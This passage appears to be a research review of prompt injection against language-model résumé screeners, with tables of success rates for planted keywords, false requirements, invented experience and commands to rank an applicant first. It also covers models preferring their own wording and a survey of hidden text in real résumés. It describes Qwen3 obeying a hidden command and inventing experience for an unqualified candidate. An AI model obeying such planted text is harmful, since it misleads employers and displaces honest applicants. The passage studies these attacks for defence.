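| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 11.9% | 28.7% | 7.3% | 66.2% |
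| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 28.9% | 13.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 40.0% | 6.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 16.6% | 9.1% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 99.6% | 82.4% | 99.5% |

The last two rows look so different from the rest that they need separate treatment. Across the other ten, false requirements succeeded 61 percent of the time on average, invented experience 30 percent, the instruction 21 percent and keywords 12 percent. False requirements succeeded most often on all of the ten except Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the instruction succeeded slightly more often.

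Keywords can take a résumé to the top of a simple similarity ranking, but they did little in these tests, probably because a language model's rating depends on evidence that the applicant has used a skill. An invented job provides that evidence. A false notice that the job no longer requires experience works differently, by making almost anyone a match.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the false notices ran to about a dozen statements and the "instruction" was one sentence. Some of the notices also told the model to rate every applicant a strong match. Some of the advantage of false requirements may therefore come from repetition, or from commands mixed in with the claims.

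The models also received the planted text directly, together with the web-page code meant to hide it, and in some places the text was labeled as hidden. White text in a real PDF would normally reach the model as ordinary words with no such label, so the test may understate what hidden keywords can do. But the researchers didn't extract text from files or show pages to recruiters, so the results can't show whether planted text would survive parsing or go unnoticed.

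Mu and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the end of the résumé was consistently the most effective place for planted text. With the same two rows left out, planted text succeeded 36 percent of the time in fields such as the name and job title, 32 percent at the end of the résumé, 32 percent at the start of the "About" section, and 24 percent at the end of that section. The end of the résumé was the best place on only four of the ten.

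Planted text also helped candidates who were clearly unsuitable. Three annotators with hiring experience judged 61 pairs, and all three answered "not a match" for 19 of them. Without planted text, the models gave the same verdict 94.7 percent of the time. With it, they raised the verdict in 42.2 percent of cases, about the same as the average for all candidates in the table. However, candidates at the lowest level also have the most room to rise.

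### What does a 95 percent success rate mean?

With GPT-5 Mini, planted text succeeded about 95 percent of the time in every position at minimal reasoning, and between 17 and 26 percent of the time at high reasoning. Mu and colleagues take this as their clearest sign that reasoning protects a screener, but the effect was much smaller for other models. Averaged over the four kinds of text, reasoning lowered the success rate for Qwen3 8B from 46 to 35 percent, and more reasoning lowered it for GPT-OSS-120B only from 30 to 29 percent.

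The verdicts that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini gave before anyone planted anything may explain part of the gap. A candidate who already has the top verdict can't rise, so

highest possible success rate = 1 − share already rated "strong match"

A success rate of 95 percent is therefore possible only if the model, set to minimal reasoning, had given the top verdict to at most 5 percent of the unaltered profiles. Invented experience succeeded 99.6 percent of the time with GPT-5, so GPT-5 can have given almost none of the unaltered profiles the top verdict. Mu and colleagues don't report how many candidates the models placed at each of the lower levels.

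Some other models left less room for planted text to raise ratings. On a set of 463 pairs, DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B rated 34.1 percent of the candidates a strong match without any planted text, so planted text could have succeeded with at most 65.9 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave that rating to only 1.3 percent. A strict screener can look more vulnerable than a generous one just because it has more candidates left to promote. But strictness alone doesn't determine how often planted text succeeds, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was very strict and still resisted most of it.

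Oddly, the content of the added text also hardly mattered. Keywords succeeded 94 percent of the time with GPT-5 Mini at minimal reasoning, against an average of 12 percent elsewhere. The model may have raised its verdict for almost any addition, or its first verdicts may have been abnormally low. Adding harmless text to the same profiles would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't report such a control. The researchers suspect that the way OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be helpful made it easier to steer. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 Mini had the same training at high reasoning.

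The ceiling can also make an effect look weaker than it is. Qwen3 8B without reasoning rated 19.0 percent of the 463 candidates a strong match, so only the other 81.0 percent could rise. In a run that seems to have used the same model and pairs, false requirements raised the verdict for 80.9 percent of candidates, nearly all of those who could rise. This larger run is useful because the main run may have tested this model on very few pairs. The main run's percentages for this model in the table are all multiples of 1.25, allowing for rounding, as they would be if 20 pairs were each tested in four places.

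The employer's choice of model may affect an applicant's chances more than planted claims or instructions do. With no planted text, DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B rated 80.3 percent of candidates as at least a potential match, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated only 19.9 percent of the same candidates that highly.

### One added sentence among equal applicants

A recruiter with a long list may care less about the verdict than about who is at the top. Baxi and colleagues therefore measured rank gain, the number of places an applicant rises because of the planted text:

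rank gain = place without the planted text − place with it

The bakery applicant who moved from seventh to third place has a rank gain of 7 − 3 = 4. Each of the four applicants they passed has a rank gain of −1.

The researchers wrote ten synthetic résumés from a single template for one IT support job. All ten showed five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In each of 100 rounds, a model ranked the résumés, presented in random order, with and without an extra sentence in one of them. The sentence either praised the applicant as exceptionally well qualified or told the model to rank that applicant above everyone else. Neither version added a skill or qualification.

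On DeepSeek-V3.2, praise gained 4.2 places on average and a command 4.1. On GPT-4o-mini, praise gained only 0.6 places and a command 2.4.

The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 are close to the maximum. Praise raised the applicant's rank 86 percent of the time, and the applicant's average place with praise was 1.3. The highest possible rate was 90 percent, because one in ten applicants was already first. The average place among ten is 5.5, so an applicant who always finished first would gain 4.5 places on average.

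GPT-4o-mini's response to praise is harder to interpret. The sentence of praise improved the rank only 7.4 percent of the time, yet the average gain was 0.638 places. If both figures are right, each success raised the rank by at least 8.6 places on average, when the most anyone can rise is nine. Either the praise nearly always had no effect but occasionally moved someone from the bottom of the list to the top, or one of the two figures is wrong.

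This test strongly favours planted text. The prompt forbade ties, so the model had to distinguish between equally good applicants, and only one of them had an added sentence. Baxi and colleagues report no comparison with a neutral sentence, which might have shown how much of the gain came from the praise rather than from simply being different.

A ranking is also easier to change than a verdict. In tests on GPT-4o-mini, a command improved the applicant's rank 60 percent of the time, while the instruction used by Mu and colleagues raised the verdict only 13 percent of the time. Both the wording and the task differed. A slight preference is enough to reorder ten equal applicants, but a verdict changes only if the applicant crosses the line between two levels.

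### What happens when many applicants do it?

Baxi and colleagues then planted the sentence in more of the ten résumés, from two up to all ten. They tried every combination, which meant 252 rankings per round when five applicants took part, and cut the number of rounds to 30 to limit the cost. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the gain shrank with each additional participant, and both the gain and the success rate came close to zero once about 80 percent of the applicants had planted the sentence. GPT-4o-mini showed the same decline for commands, but praise had so little effect on it to begin with that the gain could hardly shrink.

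Much of the decline is simple arithmetic, because there is only one first place and nobody can rise unless someone else falls. Suppose k out of N applicants plant the sentence and the model obediently puts all of them at the top. Their average place is then (k + 1) / 2. Without the sentence it would have been (N + 1) / 2, so

highest possible average gain = (N − k) / 2

If only one of ten applicants plants text, that applicant can gain 4.5 places on average. If five do, they can gain an average of 2.5 places each. With eight, the average gain falls to 1 place, and if all ten do it, there is no average gain.

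The arithmetic explains only part of the decline, though. If eight people planted the sentence and the model obeyed, each would pass any of the two honest applicants who had been above them, and about two-thirds of the eight would rise by at least one place. But in the experiment the success rate was already close to zero when eight people planted it, so the sentence must also have become less effective. Baxi and colleagues suggest that it no longer distinguished one applicant from another.

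If five of ten applicants plant the sentence and the model follows it, the five honest applicants fall by 2.5 places on average. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each applicant has a reason to plant the sentence whatever the others do, but nobody gains if everyone does it.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found the same pattern when language models recommended skincare products. They listed one well-known brand with nine invented ones and gave all ten the same price, rating and description. The models always chose the well-known brand. When one invented brand added authoritative claims, such as made-up clinical evidence, it got 80 percent of the recommendations. When all nine added such claims, each got less than 1 percent and the well-known brand rose back to 94 percent. Invented brands that made no such claims when others did got no recommendations.

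Hiring seems to be far from that point. Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about 1 percent of real résumés, so an applicant who plants text today would usually have few rivals doing the same. The experiments show the largest gains in that situation.

### Can a weaker applicant pass a stronger one?

Compared with deciding between equally qualified candidates, planted text does more harm if it puts a worse candidate ahead of a better one. Baxi and colleagues tested whether it could do this by giving half of the ten applicants ten years of experience and the other half five years. One applicant at a time had the planted sentence.

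| Model and sentence | Stronger applicant: gain | Stronger: success | Weaker applicant: gain | Weaker: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | 1.5 | 59% | 3.0 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, command | 2.0 | 79% | 6.5 | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini, praise | 0.1 | 14% | 0.0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, command | 1.0 | 49% | 2.6 | 46% |
| Highest possible | 2.0 | 80% | 7.0 | 100% |

The last row assumes that without planted text the model would put the five stronger applicants in places 1 to 5. Their average place would be 3, so they could gain at most 2 places on average. The weaker applicants would hold places 6 to 10, with an average of 8, and could gain up to 7 on average.

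With commands on DeepSeek-V3.2, weaker applicants overtook stronger ones more often than "occasionally", the word Baxi and colleagues use. The five weaker applicants started no worse than 8th on average, so a gain of 6.5 places left them at 1.5 or better, which means they finished first about half the time or more. The stronger applicants gained less only because they started closer to the top, and a command moved them almost all the way there.

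Praise helped applicants less when they were weaker than their competitors. With DeepSeek-V3.2, praise gained applicants 4.2 of a possible 4.5 places among equals, but gained weaker applicants only 3.0 of a possible 7. For these weaker applicants, praise failed more often than it worked, but when it worked, it raised them by at least seven places on average, past most or all of the stronger candidates. With GPT-4o-mini, praise had no effect on weaker applicants' rank, but a command improved it nearly half the time.

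"Weaker" here means less experienced, since everyone met the job's minimum of five years. The résumés were short lists of plain text with few other differences between them. Real résumés would give a model much more information to compare. The researchers present their results as evidence of when rankings are vulnerable and don't claim that the gains would be as large elsewhere.

### Do newer models resist?

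The models in these two studies are mostly small, old or both. Four of the twelve rows in the table by Mu and colleagues are for models with 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. Only a few tests cover newer models.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested résumés with planted text on three models from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra, and on the older GPT-OSS-120B. Some résumés contained an order to shortlist the applicant. Others claimed that the company had approved an exception, or asked the model to accept related experience in place of a required qualification. When the screening prompt offered no protection, three of the four models often complied, in up to about 96 percent of cases. At least two of those three were 2026 models, so using a newer model is not enough protection by itself. Marking the résumé as untrusted material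 lowered the rate sharply for most of them.

All four are open models. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that leading commercial models did better, although their task was grading student essays and research papers. Over roughly 40,000 trials, hidden commands to award full marks hardly changed the grades from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro's grades rose by more than 10 percentage points when a long command appeared at the start or in the middle of a research paper. GPT-4o-mini's grades rose by nearly 20 points on average.

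Baxi and colleagues used two models, of which GPT-4o-mini was the more resistant, so their results probably overstate what a single sentence would achieve against the best commercial models. GPT-5.2 also resisted with its reasoning switched off, so the 95 percent rate for GPT-5 Mini seems peculiar to that model or that test rather than general to models that answer without reasoning. But Wanjura and colleagues tried only simple commands, and planted text has less chance to break a tie when a model grades one paper against a fixed scheme than when it ranks ten similar applicants.

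More capable models do not always resist manipulation better. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025) reports that in document-ranking experiments, stronger models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B were easier to manipulate, perhaps because they follow instructions more faithfully, including planted ones.

Reasoning can also fail to protect a model from planted commands. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) tested two versions of Qwen3 30B, one with reasoning and one without, on three invented candidates for a data science job. Both chose the best-qualified candidate, who had a doctorate. Wirth then hid a command in the résumé of the worst, a business graduate whose only work experience was as a supermarket cashier, and both versions recommended him. The version without reasoning invented technical experience for him, which a recruiter could have checked against the résumé. The reasoning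 version planned its case first, then argued that, as a native German speaker, he would fit in best at the company's Mannheim office. This small case study can't show how often reasoning fails, but it shows that a model can use reasoning to carry out a planted command more convincingly.

### How much would a false qualification gain?

As well as planting commands, applicants can claim skills they lack. Another experiment by Roy and colleagues measures how much such claims could help, though they weren't studying false claims. They wrote résumés for 14 jobs in India, in fields from software to surgery, each with all the required qualifications. They then removed up to three of these, or added up to three that the employer preferred but didn't require, and had each model judge every version 20 times.

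A model can't tell real qualifications from invented ones by the résumé alone. The drop caused by removing three required qualifications therefore also shows how much an applicant without them could gain by inventing them in the same words.

| Model | Jobs where three required qualifications raised the score | Jobs where they raised the chance of being shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
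| GPT-OSS-120B | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 13 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The false claims would nearly always raise a score out of 100, but whether they changed the shortlisting decision would depend heavily on the model. MiniMax-M3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra often shortlisted applicants just as readily when their résumés lacked the qualifications, so lying about them would not have improved an applicant's chances. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 scored the complete résumé 72.0 and the one missing three requirements 59.5, but shortlisted both every time.

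Inventing preferred qualifications would help even less with the decision to shortlist. Adding three preferred qualifications raised the score for at least 9 of the 14 jobs on every model, but made shortlisting more likely for at most 4, partly because many of these applicants were already certain to be shortlisted. An invented qualification could still matter if the employer ranks applicants by score and interviews only the top few.

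A résumé's position in the prompt can matter as much as its claims. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to choose the better of two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time when it came first. Applicants usually can't control the order, but with those two models, being listed first could cancel the advantage of a qualification, whether real or invented.

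## Does having a language model rewrite a résumé raise its chances?

A language model can reword a résumé without hiding anything or adding a false claim. In tests where the same model compared its version with the applicant's, it usually chose its own. These tests used short texts and did not follow applicants through an employer's automated screening. The evidence from real hiring is about human employers. They were slightly more likely to hire people whose writing had been corrected by software, but they gave less weight to tailored cover letters once software could write them.

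### Do models favour their own writing?

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models came into wide use. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest. They then gave the same model both summaries, in random order, and asked it to pick the stronger candidate. They did not give it the rest of the résumé or a job advertisement.

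The researchers measured self-preference as a difference between two shares:

self-preference = share of pairs where the model chose its own text − share where it chose the other text

A model with no preference would score zero. A score of 82 percent means the model chose its own summary in 91 percent of pairs and the person's in 9 percent. Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries, with scores from 26 to 98 percent.

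The models may have chosen their own summaries because those were better, so Xu and colleagues controlled for quality in two ways. First, they used a statistical model to adjust for differences in length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. After this adjustment, the five models they class as larger still had scores of 67 to 82 percent. Second, they had people compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when these readers preferred the human-written ones.

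Neither control fully separates style from content. In one example, the person's summary mentions a friendly attitude and a wish to work in customer service, while GPT-4o's version lists a degree, two languages and four previous jobs. Those facts were elsewhere in the résumé, but the judge was given only the summaries, so there was good reason to choose GPT-4o's. That choice would be less justified for a screener that read the whole résumé.

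### When the model only changes the wording

Xu and colleagues also ran a test closer to true paraphrase, in which they told each model to polish the person's own summary without adding or removing facts. The table shows self-preference in both tests after statistical controls, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| Model | New summary written from the résumé | Person's summary reworded |
|---|---|---|
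| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1% | −6% |

The preference shrank for every model that had one, which suggests the choice of facts explained part of the original result. But rewording alone still had a large effect. Even GPT-4o, at 49 percent, chose its own wording in about three-quarters of pairs.

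Some of the rewording also made the applicant sound better. One person wrote that they were motivated to "maintain customer satisfaction". Llama 3.3 70B changed this to a dedication to "delivering exceptional customer satisfaction", a slightly bigger claim, although its instructions ruled out exaggeration. A recruiter might not notice the difference.

### Familiar phrasing or better writing?

Xu and colleagues suggest that models favour their own writing because they recognise its style. They base this on earlier research, which found that models better at recognising their own text also prefer it more. If recognition were the whole explanation, each model should also prefer its own text to another model's.

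When GPT-4o judged reworded résumé summaries, it preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own by 21 percentage points and Llama 3.3 70B's by 25. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B also preferred their own wording to GPT-4o's, by 23 and 33 points respectively. An applicant whose employer used GPT-4o would therefore have done better to have one of the other two models reword the summary. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each preferred their own wording to the other's by 6 to 9 points, so self-preference may play some part, but most of the pattern looks like the models favoring the same kinds of writing.

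*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a similar result. Eleven models each wrote one cover letter for each of 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, 5,500 letters in all. Other runs scored the candidates' CVs alone, to compare the candidates without model-written text. The judging models favoured letters by certain writer models regardless of the candidate's quality.

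A screener can also react to a résumé's presentation when authorship isn't a factor. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote several versions of résumés for invented candidates, varying the wording, structure and polish, and discarded any version that changed the evidence of a candidate's qualifications. They tested open models in six set-ups. Screeners that were better at identifying stronger candidates did not tend to give more stable results across versions of the same candidate's résumé.

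None of this shows whether the favoured wording is clearer or just more familiar. To find out, researchers could ask people to extract the same facts from both versions and measure their speed and accuracy. If people understood both equally well and a model still favoured its own version, clarity could not explain the preference.

### From paired choices to a shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting 30 times for each of 24 occupations. Each time, a model picked four of ten summaries. People had written five of them, and the other five were the model's own versions for the same candidates, so an unbiased model would pick two of each on average. Averaged over three judging models, the models' own versions were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than the human-written ones, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business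 jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automotive work.

If "60 percent more likely" is taken literally, the model's summaries filled about 2.5 of the four places and the human-written ones about 1.5. But Xu and colleagues use "more likely" elsewhere for a difference in percentage points. If they do so here, the gap is wider.

The simulation included no summaries by other models, so it can't show whether an applicant needs the same model as the employer or whether any good model would work. It also gave only half the pool the advantage, which would disappear if the same model wrote all ten summaries, as it did in the tests by Baxi and colleagues when praise and commands were widespread.

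Xu and colleagues then tried two ways to reduce the bias against human writing. Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text and judge only the content lowered self-preference from 82 to 61 percent for GPT-4o, from 72 to 60 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and from 79 to 30 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Combining each model with two very small ones and taking the majority vote lowered it further, to between 23 and 30 percent.

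The vote may have reduced the bias partly by making the decisions more random. If the two small models had each chosen at random, they would have halved any preference the larger model had, cutting GPT-4o's bias from 82 to 41 percent. They would also have weakened its preference for better candidates. Xu and colleagues report how far the bias fell, but not whether the panel still picked the better candidate when there was one.

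### What happened with human employers

Three studies of online freelance markets measured how better or more tailored writing affected real hiring decisions by human employers, not places on an automated shortlist. The platforms used software to rank or recommend workers, but it did not take the quality of their writing into account.

van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, report a randomised trial with 480,948 people who joined one such market in June and July 2021. Half of them got a tool that underlined mistakes in their profile, which served as their résumé, and suggested corrections. The tool did not write text for them. Among the 194,700 whose profiles were complete and approved, 3.34 percent of those with the tool found work in their first month, compared with 3.09 percent of those without it. This is an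 increase of 8 percent, or about one extra person hired for every 400 who had the tool.

The researchers compare two explanations. In the "signaling view", good writing is evidence of ability, so writing help makes weak applicants look stronger and should leave employers disappointed. In the "clarity view", good writing helps employers understand what an applicant can do. Employers rated workers with the tool 8.84 out of 10 and those without it 8.835, which the researchers take as support for the clarity view.

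The ratings might not show whether employers were less satisfied with the workers who were hired because of the tool. If the tool didn't stop anyone in the group from being hired, these workers made up only about 7 percent of the group's hires. Even if employers had rated each of them a full point lower, the group's average rating would have fallen by 0.07, which is within the margin of error of 0.10. Van Inwegen and colleagues calculate that they would probably have detected a much smaller difference among these workers, but that is hard to reconcile with the margin of error.

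Things changed when software began to write whole applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com from 2021 to 2024. Each included a price and a short proposal that was in effect a cover letter. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the details of the job, and compared applications from before and after the release of ChatGPT.

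Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) improved the applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less. From March 2024, the same increase was worth only $15. The scores had also become more spread out, so the value of a single point fell by a larger proportion, from about $9 to $3. Before ChatGPT, tailored proposals tended to come from applicants who had spent time on the job post, and those applicants were more likely to complete the work successfully. But among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, those that took less time had higher scores.

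Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about workers' ability from their proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. These figures come from an economic model fitted to the earlier data, so they estimate the effect of losing that information completely, not what happened after ChatGPT.

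*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looked more closely at the launch of the platform's AI writing tool in April 2023. It compared workers on the paid plans that included the tool with workers who could not use it. Access made cover letters more tailored. It also appeared to raise the chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by 5.2 percent, but the callback estimate did not hold up under further checks. Across the market, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 percent. People who tailored their own letters also lost part of their advantage, because employers couldn't tell which applicants had used the tool.

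### Scoring every résumé twice

If a better tool gives an applicant a better score, an employer could offer the same help to everyone. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) propose that the employer rewrite every résumé with its own language model, score both versions and keep the higher score.

Their mathematical model divides a résumé into facts, such as skills and experience, and style. A rewrite keeps the facts and replaces the style with whatever the language model tends to produce, so the result depends partly on luck. Two groups of applicants are equally qualified, but one has a better language model. Rewriting costs nothing, and each applicant submits whichever version will score higher. The employer doesn't know who used which tool, and sets a pass mark that keeps out every unqualified applicant and lets through as many qualified ones as possible.

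Suppose two equally skilled cake decorators apply to the bakery, and both original résumés fall below the pass mark. One has a strong language model, whose rewrite has a 60 percent chance of passing. The other has a weak one, with a 20 percent chance. If the bakery's own rewrite has a 50 percent chance, an applicant fails only when both rewrites fail:

chance of passing = 1 − (1 − applicant's chance) × (1 − employer's chance)

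strong model: 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

weak model: 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60

Both applicants do better, and the gap between them falls from 40 to 20 percentage points. More rewrites would shrink the gap further. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually disappears if the employer keeps rewriting the résumés with a model at least as good as the best one applicants have.

But double scoring also gives unqualified applicants a second chance. The proof that it can't widen the gap or reject more qualified people applies only if the pass mark stays the same. Cohen and colleagues show that the mark will stay the same if the employer's language model is no better than the best one available to applicants. If the employer's model is stronger, it could lift unqualified applicants over the mark, and the employer would then have to raise the mark.

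An experiment tested double scoring on 520 real résumés from designers and project managers, using an open-source program that scores résumés by their similarity to the job advertisement. Half the applicants had GPT-4o, the same model as the employer, and the other half had no language model. For a project manager job, double scoring raised the share of qualified applicants who passed from 11 to 14 percent and cut the gap between the groups from 10 to 5 percentage points. For a design job, the share rose from 22 to 38 percent and the gap fell from 27 points to 1. When the second group had GPT-4o-mini instead, the gap was at most 4 points without double scoring and hardly changed with it.

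The scoring program compared words, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a language model that favours its own style. Double scoring might also help with such a model, since every applicant would have one version in the employer's preferred wording.

### Is an honest rewrite manipulation?

Cohen and colleagues call these rewrites manipulations, although they told the language models not to add facts. The label fits the literal definition of shortlist manipulation because the score rises while the qualifications stay the same.

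The case for the label is that employers have a limited number of interviews, so an applicant who rises because of a better tool pushes someone else down. In another test, Cohen and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite résumés from the wrong occupation. The rewritten résumés scored about the same for a product manager job as unaltered résumés from the right occupation. The researchers checked only a sample of the rewrites for invented facts, but the result suggests that rewriting can hide a real difference in suitability without anyone lying.

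On the other side, a résumé is supposed to communicate facts, and an applicant who communicates them better has deceived nobody. People have long had help from friends and career advisers, and a language model gives similar help to people who have neither. In the 2021 trial, more than 80 percent of jobseekers came from countries where English is not the main language, and the tool improved spelling mostly among them. Emma van Inwegen told the MIT Sloan writer Deborah Lynn Blumberg that, of two workers with the same skills and background, the one with the better-written résumé is more likely to get the job. If so, refusing applicants this help would preserve a disadvantage that may have nothing to do with the work. And if a screener scores its own phrasing higher, the fault lies with the employer's software, and using that phrasing to state true facts is no more dishonest than matching a résumé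 to the vocabulary of the job advertisement.

The second argument is stronger when the writing only conveys facts, as in a cake decorator's résumé. A copywriter's résumé is also evidence of writing skill, so an undisclosed rewrite misrepresents that skill. The Freelancer.com proposals are a harder case because employers had treated a tailored letter as a sign that the applicant had read the job post and thought about it. A letter written by software can give a false impression of that effort even if every sentence is true.

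Employers on that site adapted by relying more on evidence that was harder to produce with software. Cui and colleagues found that after the AI tool arrived, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which reflects past work on the platform, grew 22 percent stronger. This may make it harder for newcomers to get started, even if they write well and honestly.

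## How many real applications contain hidden text, and does it work?

About 1 in 100 real résumés contains text that someone seems to have hidden to influence screening software, according to the first large academic study of the practice. In most of these résumés, the hidden text consists of skills or other keywords, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 contain a command to a language model. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of interview rates with and without hidden text, so its effect on hiring is unknown.

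### How researchers searched 196,682 résumés

Zhang and colleagues studied two sets of résumés from hireEZ, which had removed names and contact details. The first contained 83,277 résumés dated July 2024 to November 2025, from a product that matches applicants to jobs. The second contained 113,405 résumés from many employers' applicant tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

The researchers built two detectors. The first checks a file for text that a person would struggle to see, such as type smaller than about 4 points or letters in nearly the same colour as the background. About 2 percent of résumés contain such text, often by accident. The second uses GPT-5 to read only the suspicious passages and judge whether someone hid them on purpose to influence screening.

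The other detector gives GPT-5 a picture of every page and the text that software extracts from the file. The model looks for words that appear only in the extracted text. This takes about 25 seconds per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds for the first detector, and costs 134 times as much. Zhang and colleagues therefore used only the first detector for their main count.

To see how far they could trust it, the researchers ran both detectors on the résumés from the matching product. Both gave a result for 62,029 résumés, and the researchers checked a selection by hand.

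| Which detector flagged the résumé | Résumés | Checked by hand | Deliberately hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the second | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The first detector's false alarms came mostly from design features, such as decorative text in the background colour or fragments of a watermark. The second detector's false alarms often occurred because the model labelled visible text as hidden.

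If the checked résumés are typical, all 517 that both detectors flagged are real cases, as are 60 percent of the 276 that only the first one flagged. The first detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is then

(517 + 0.60 × 276) / (517 + 276) = 683 / 793 = 86%

The same calculation gives 93 percent for the second detector.

### How solid is the 1 percent?

On the full collection, the first detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03 percent. It flagged 993 from the matching product (1.19 percent) and 1,037 from the tracking systems (0.91 percent). Allowing for false alarms lowers the total:

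2,030 × 0.86 / 196,682 = 0.89%

This correction assumes the detector is equally precise everywhere. Zhang and colleagues report no hand checks on the résumés from tracking systems, some of which are much older. Their checks also leave out about a quarter of the résumés from the matching product, because one detector or the other gave no valid result. In most of these cases, the second detector timed out on an unusually long document.

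Zhang and colleagues call their 1 percent a conservative lower bound, since the detector must miss some hidden text. But false alarms inflate the figure. The first detector flagged 793 of the 62,029 résumés, and the hand checks imply that only 683 of those were real cases. The second detector found 41 that the first had missed, which brings the total to 724. The raw count of 793 is therefore a lower bound only if both detectors missed at least 69 more real cases.

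A rough estimate suggests that they missed fewer. The second detector found 517 of the first one's 683 real cases, or 76 percent. If it also found 76 percent of the cases that the first one missed, then the first one missed 54, and both missed 13 of those. The number that both missed could be much higher, because both detectors rely on GPT-5 and on extractable text, so they probably miss some of the same cases.

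The 100 unflagged résumés that the researchers checked by hand can't settle the question. If a share m of the unflagged résumés contains hidden text, the chance of finding none in a random 100 is

(1 − m)^100

If the detectors had missed hidden text in 3 percent of the 61,151 résumés, the check would still have had a 5 percent chance of finding none. It is therefore compatible with about 1,800 missed cases, which would more than triple the total. If the detectors had missed 1 percent, enough to roughly double the total, the chance of finding none would have been 37 percent. The best estimate is that about 1 percent of hireEZ's résumés contain hidden text, but the researchers would have to read several thousand unflagged files to confirm it.

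It is also a count of documents, not of dishonest applicants. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, said in a Duke University press release that some applicants may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text (Kingery, 2026, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*). Max Leaming, who leads data science at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, suspects that recruiters and résumé services add some of the text themselves, since they have their own reasons to want an application to succeed (Dodds, 2025, *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*).

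### Mostly keywords, rarely commands

A language model classified the hidden text as data injection in 90.5 percent of the flagged résumés from the matching product and 95.7 percent of those from the tracking systems. Lists of skills were the most common kind in both sets. Other passages contained work experience, certificates or requirements copied from a job advertisement.

The remaining résumés contained a command. There were about 94 in the first set (9.5 percent of 993) and 45 in the second (4.3 percent of 1,037), so

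139 / 196,682 = 0.07%

or about 1 résumé in 1,400. The correction for false alarms may matter less here, because a stray watermark is unlikely to read like an order to hire someone. About 60 percent of the commands combined several techniques, for instance telling the model to forget its instructions and then dictating a verdict. Another 28 percent were simple requests. None were the strings of near-nonsense that researchers generate by computer to manipulate a particular model.

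Kingery mistakenly writes that at least 1 percent of the résumés contained hidden instructions, about 14 times the share that Zhang and colleagues found. The error is easy to make because the researchers use the term "prompt injection" so broadly. It has since spread to the press, including a Korean newspaper's account of a Business Insider article (김, 2026, *흰 바탕에 흰 글씨” 이력서에 아예 ‘AI 비밀 메시지’ 넣어…채용담당자들 ‘발칵’*).

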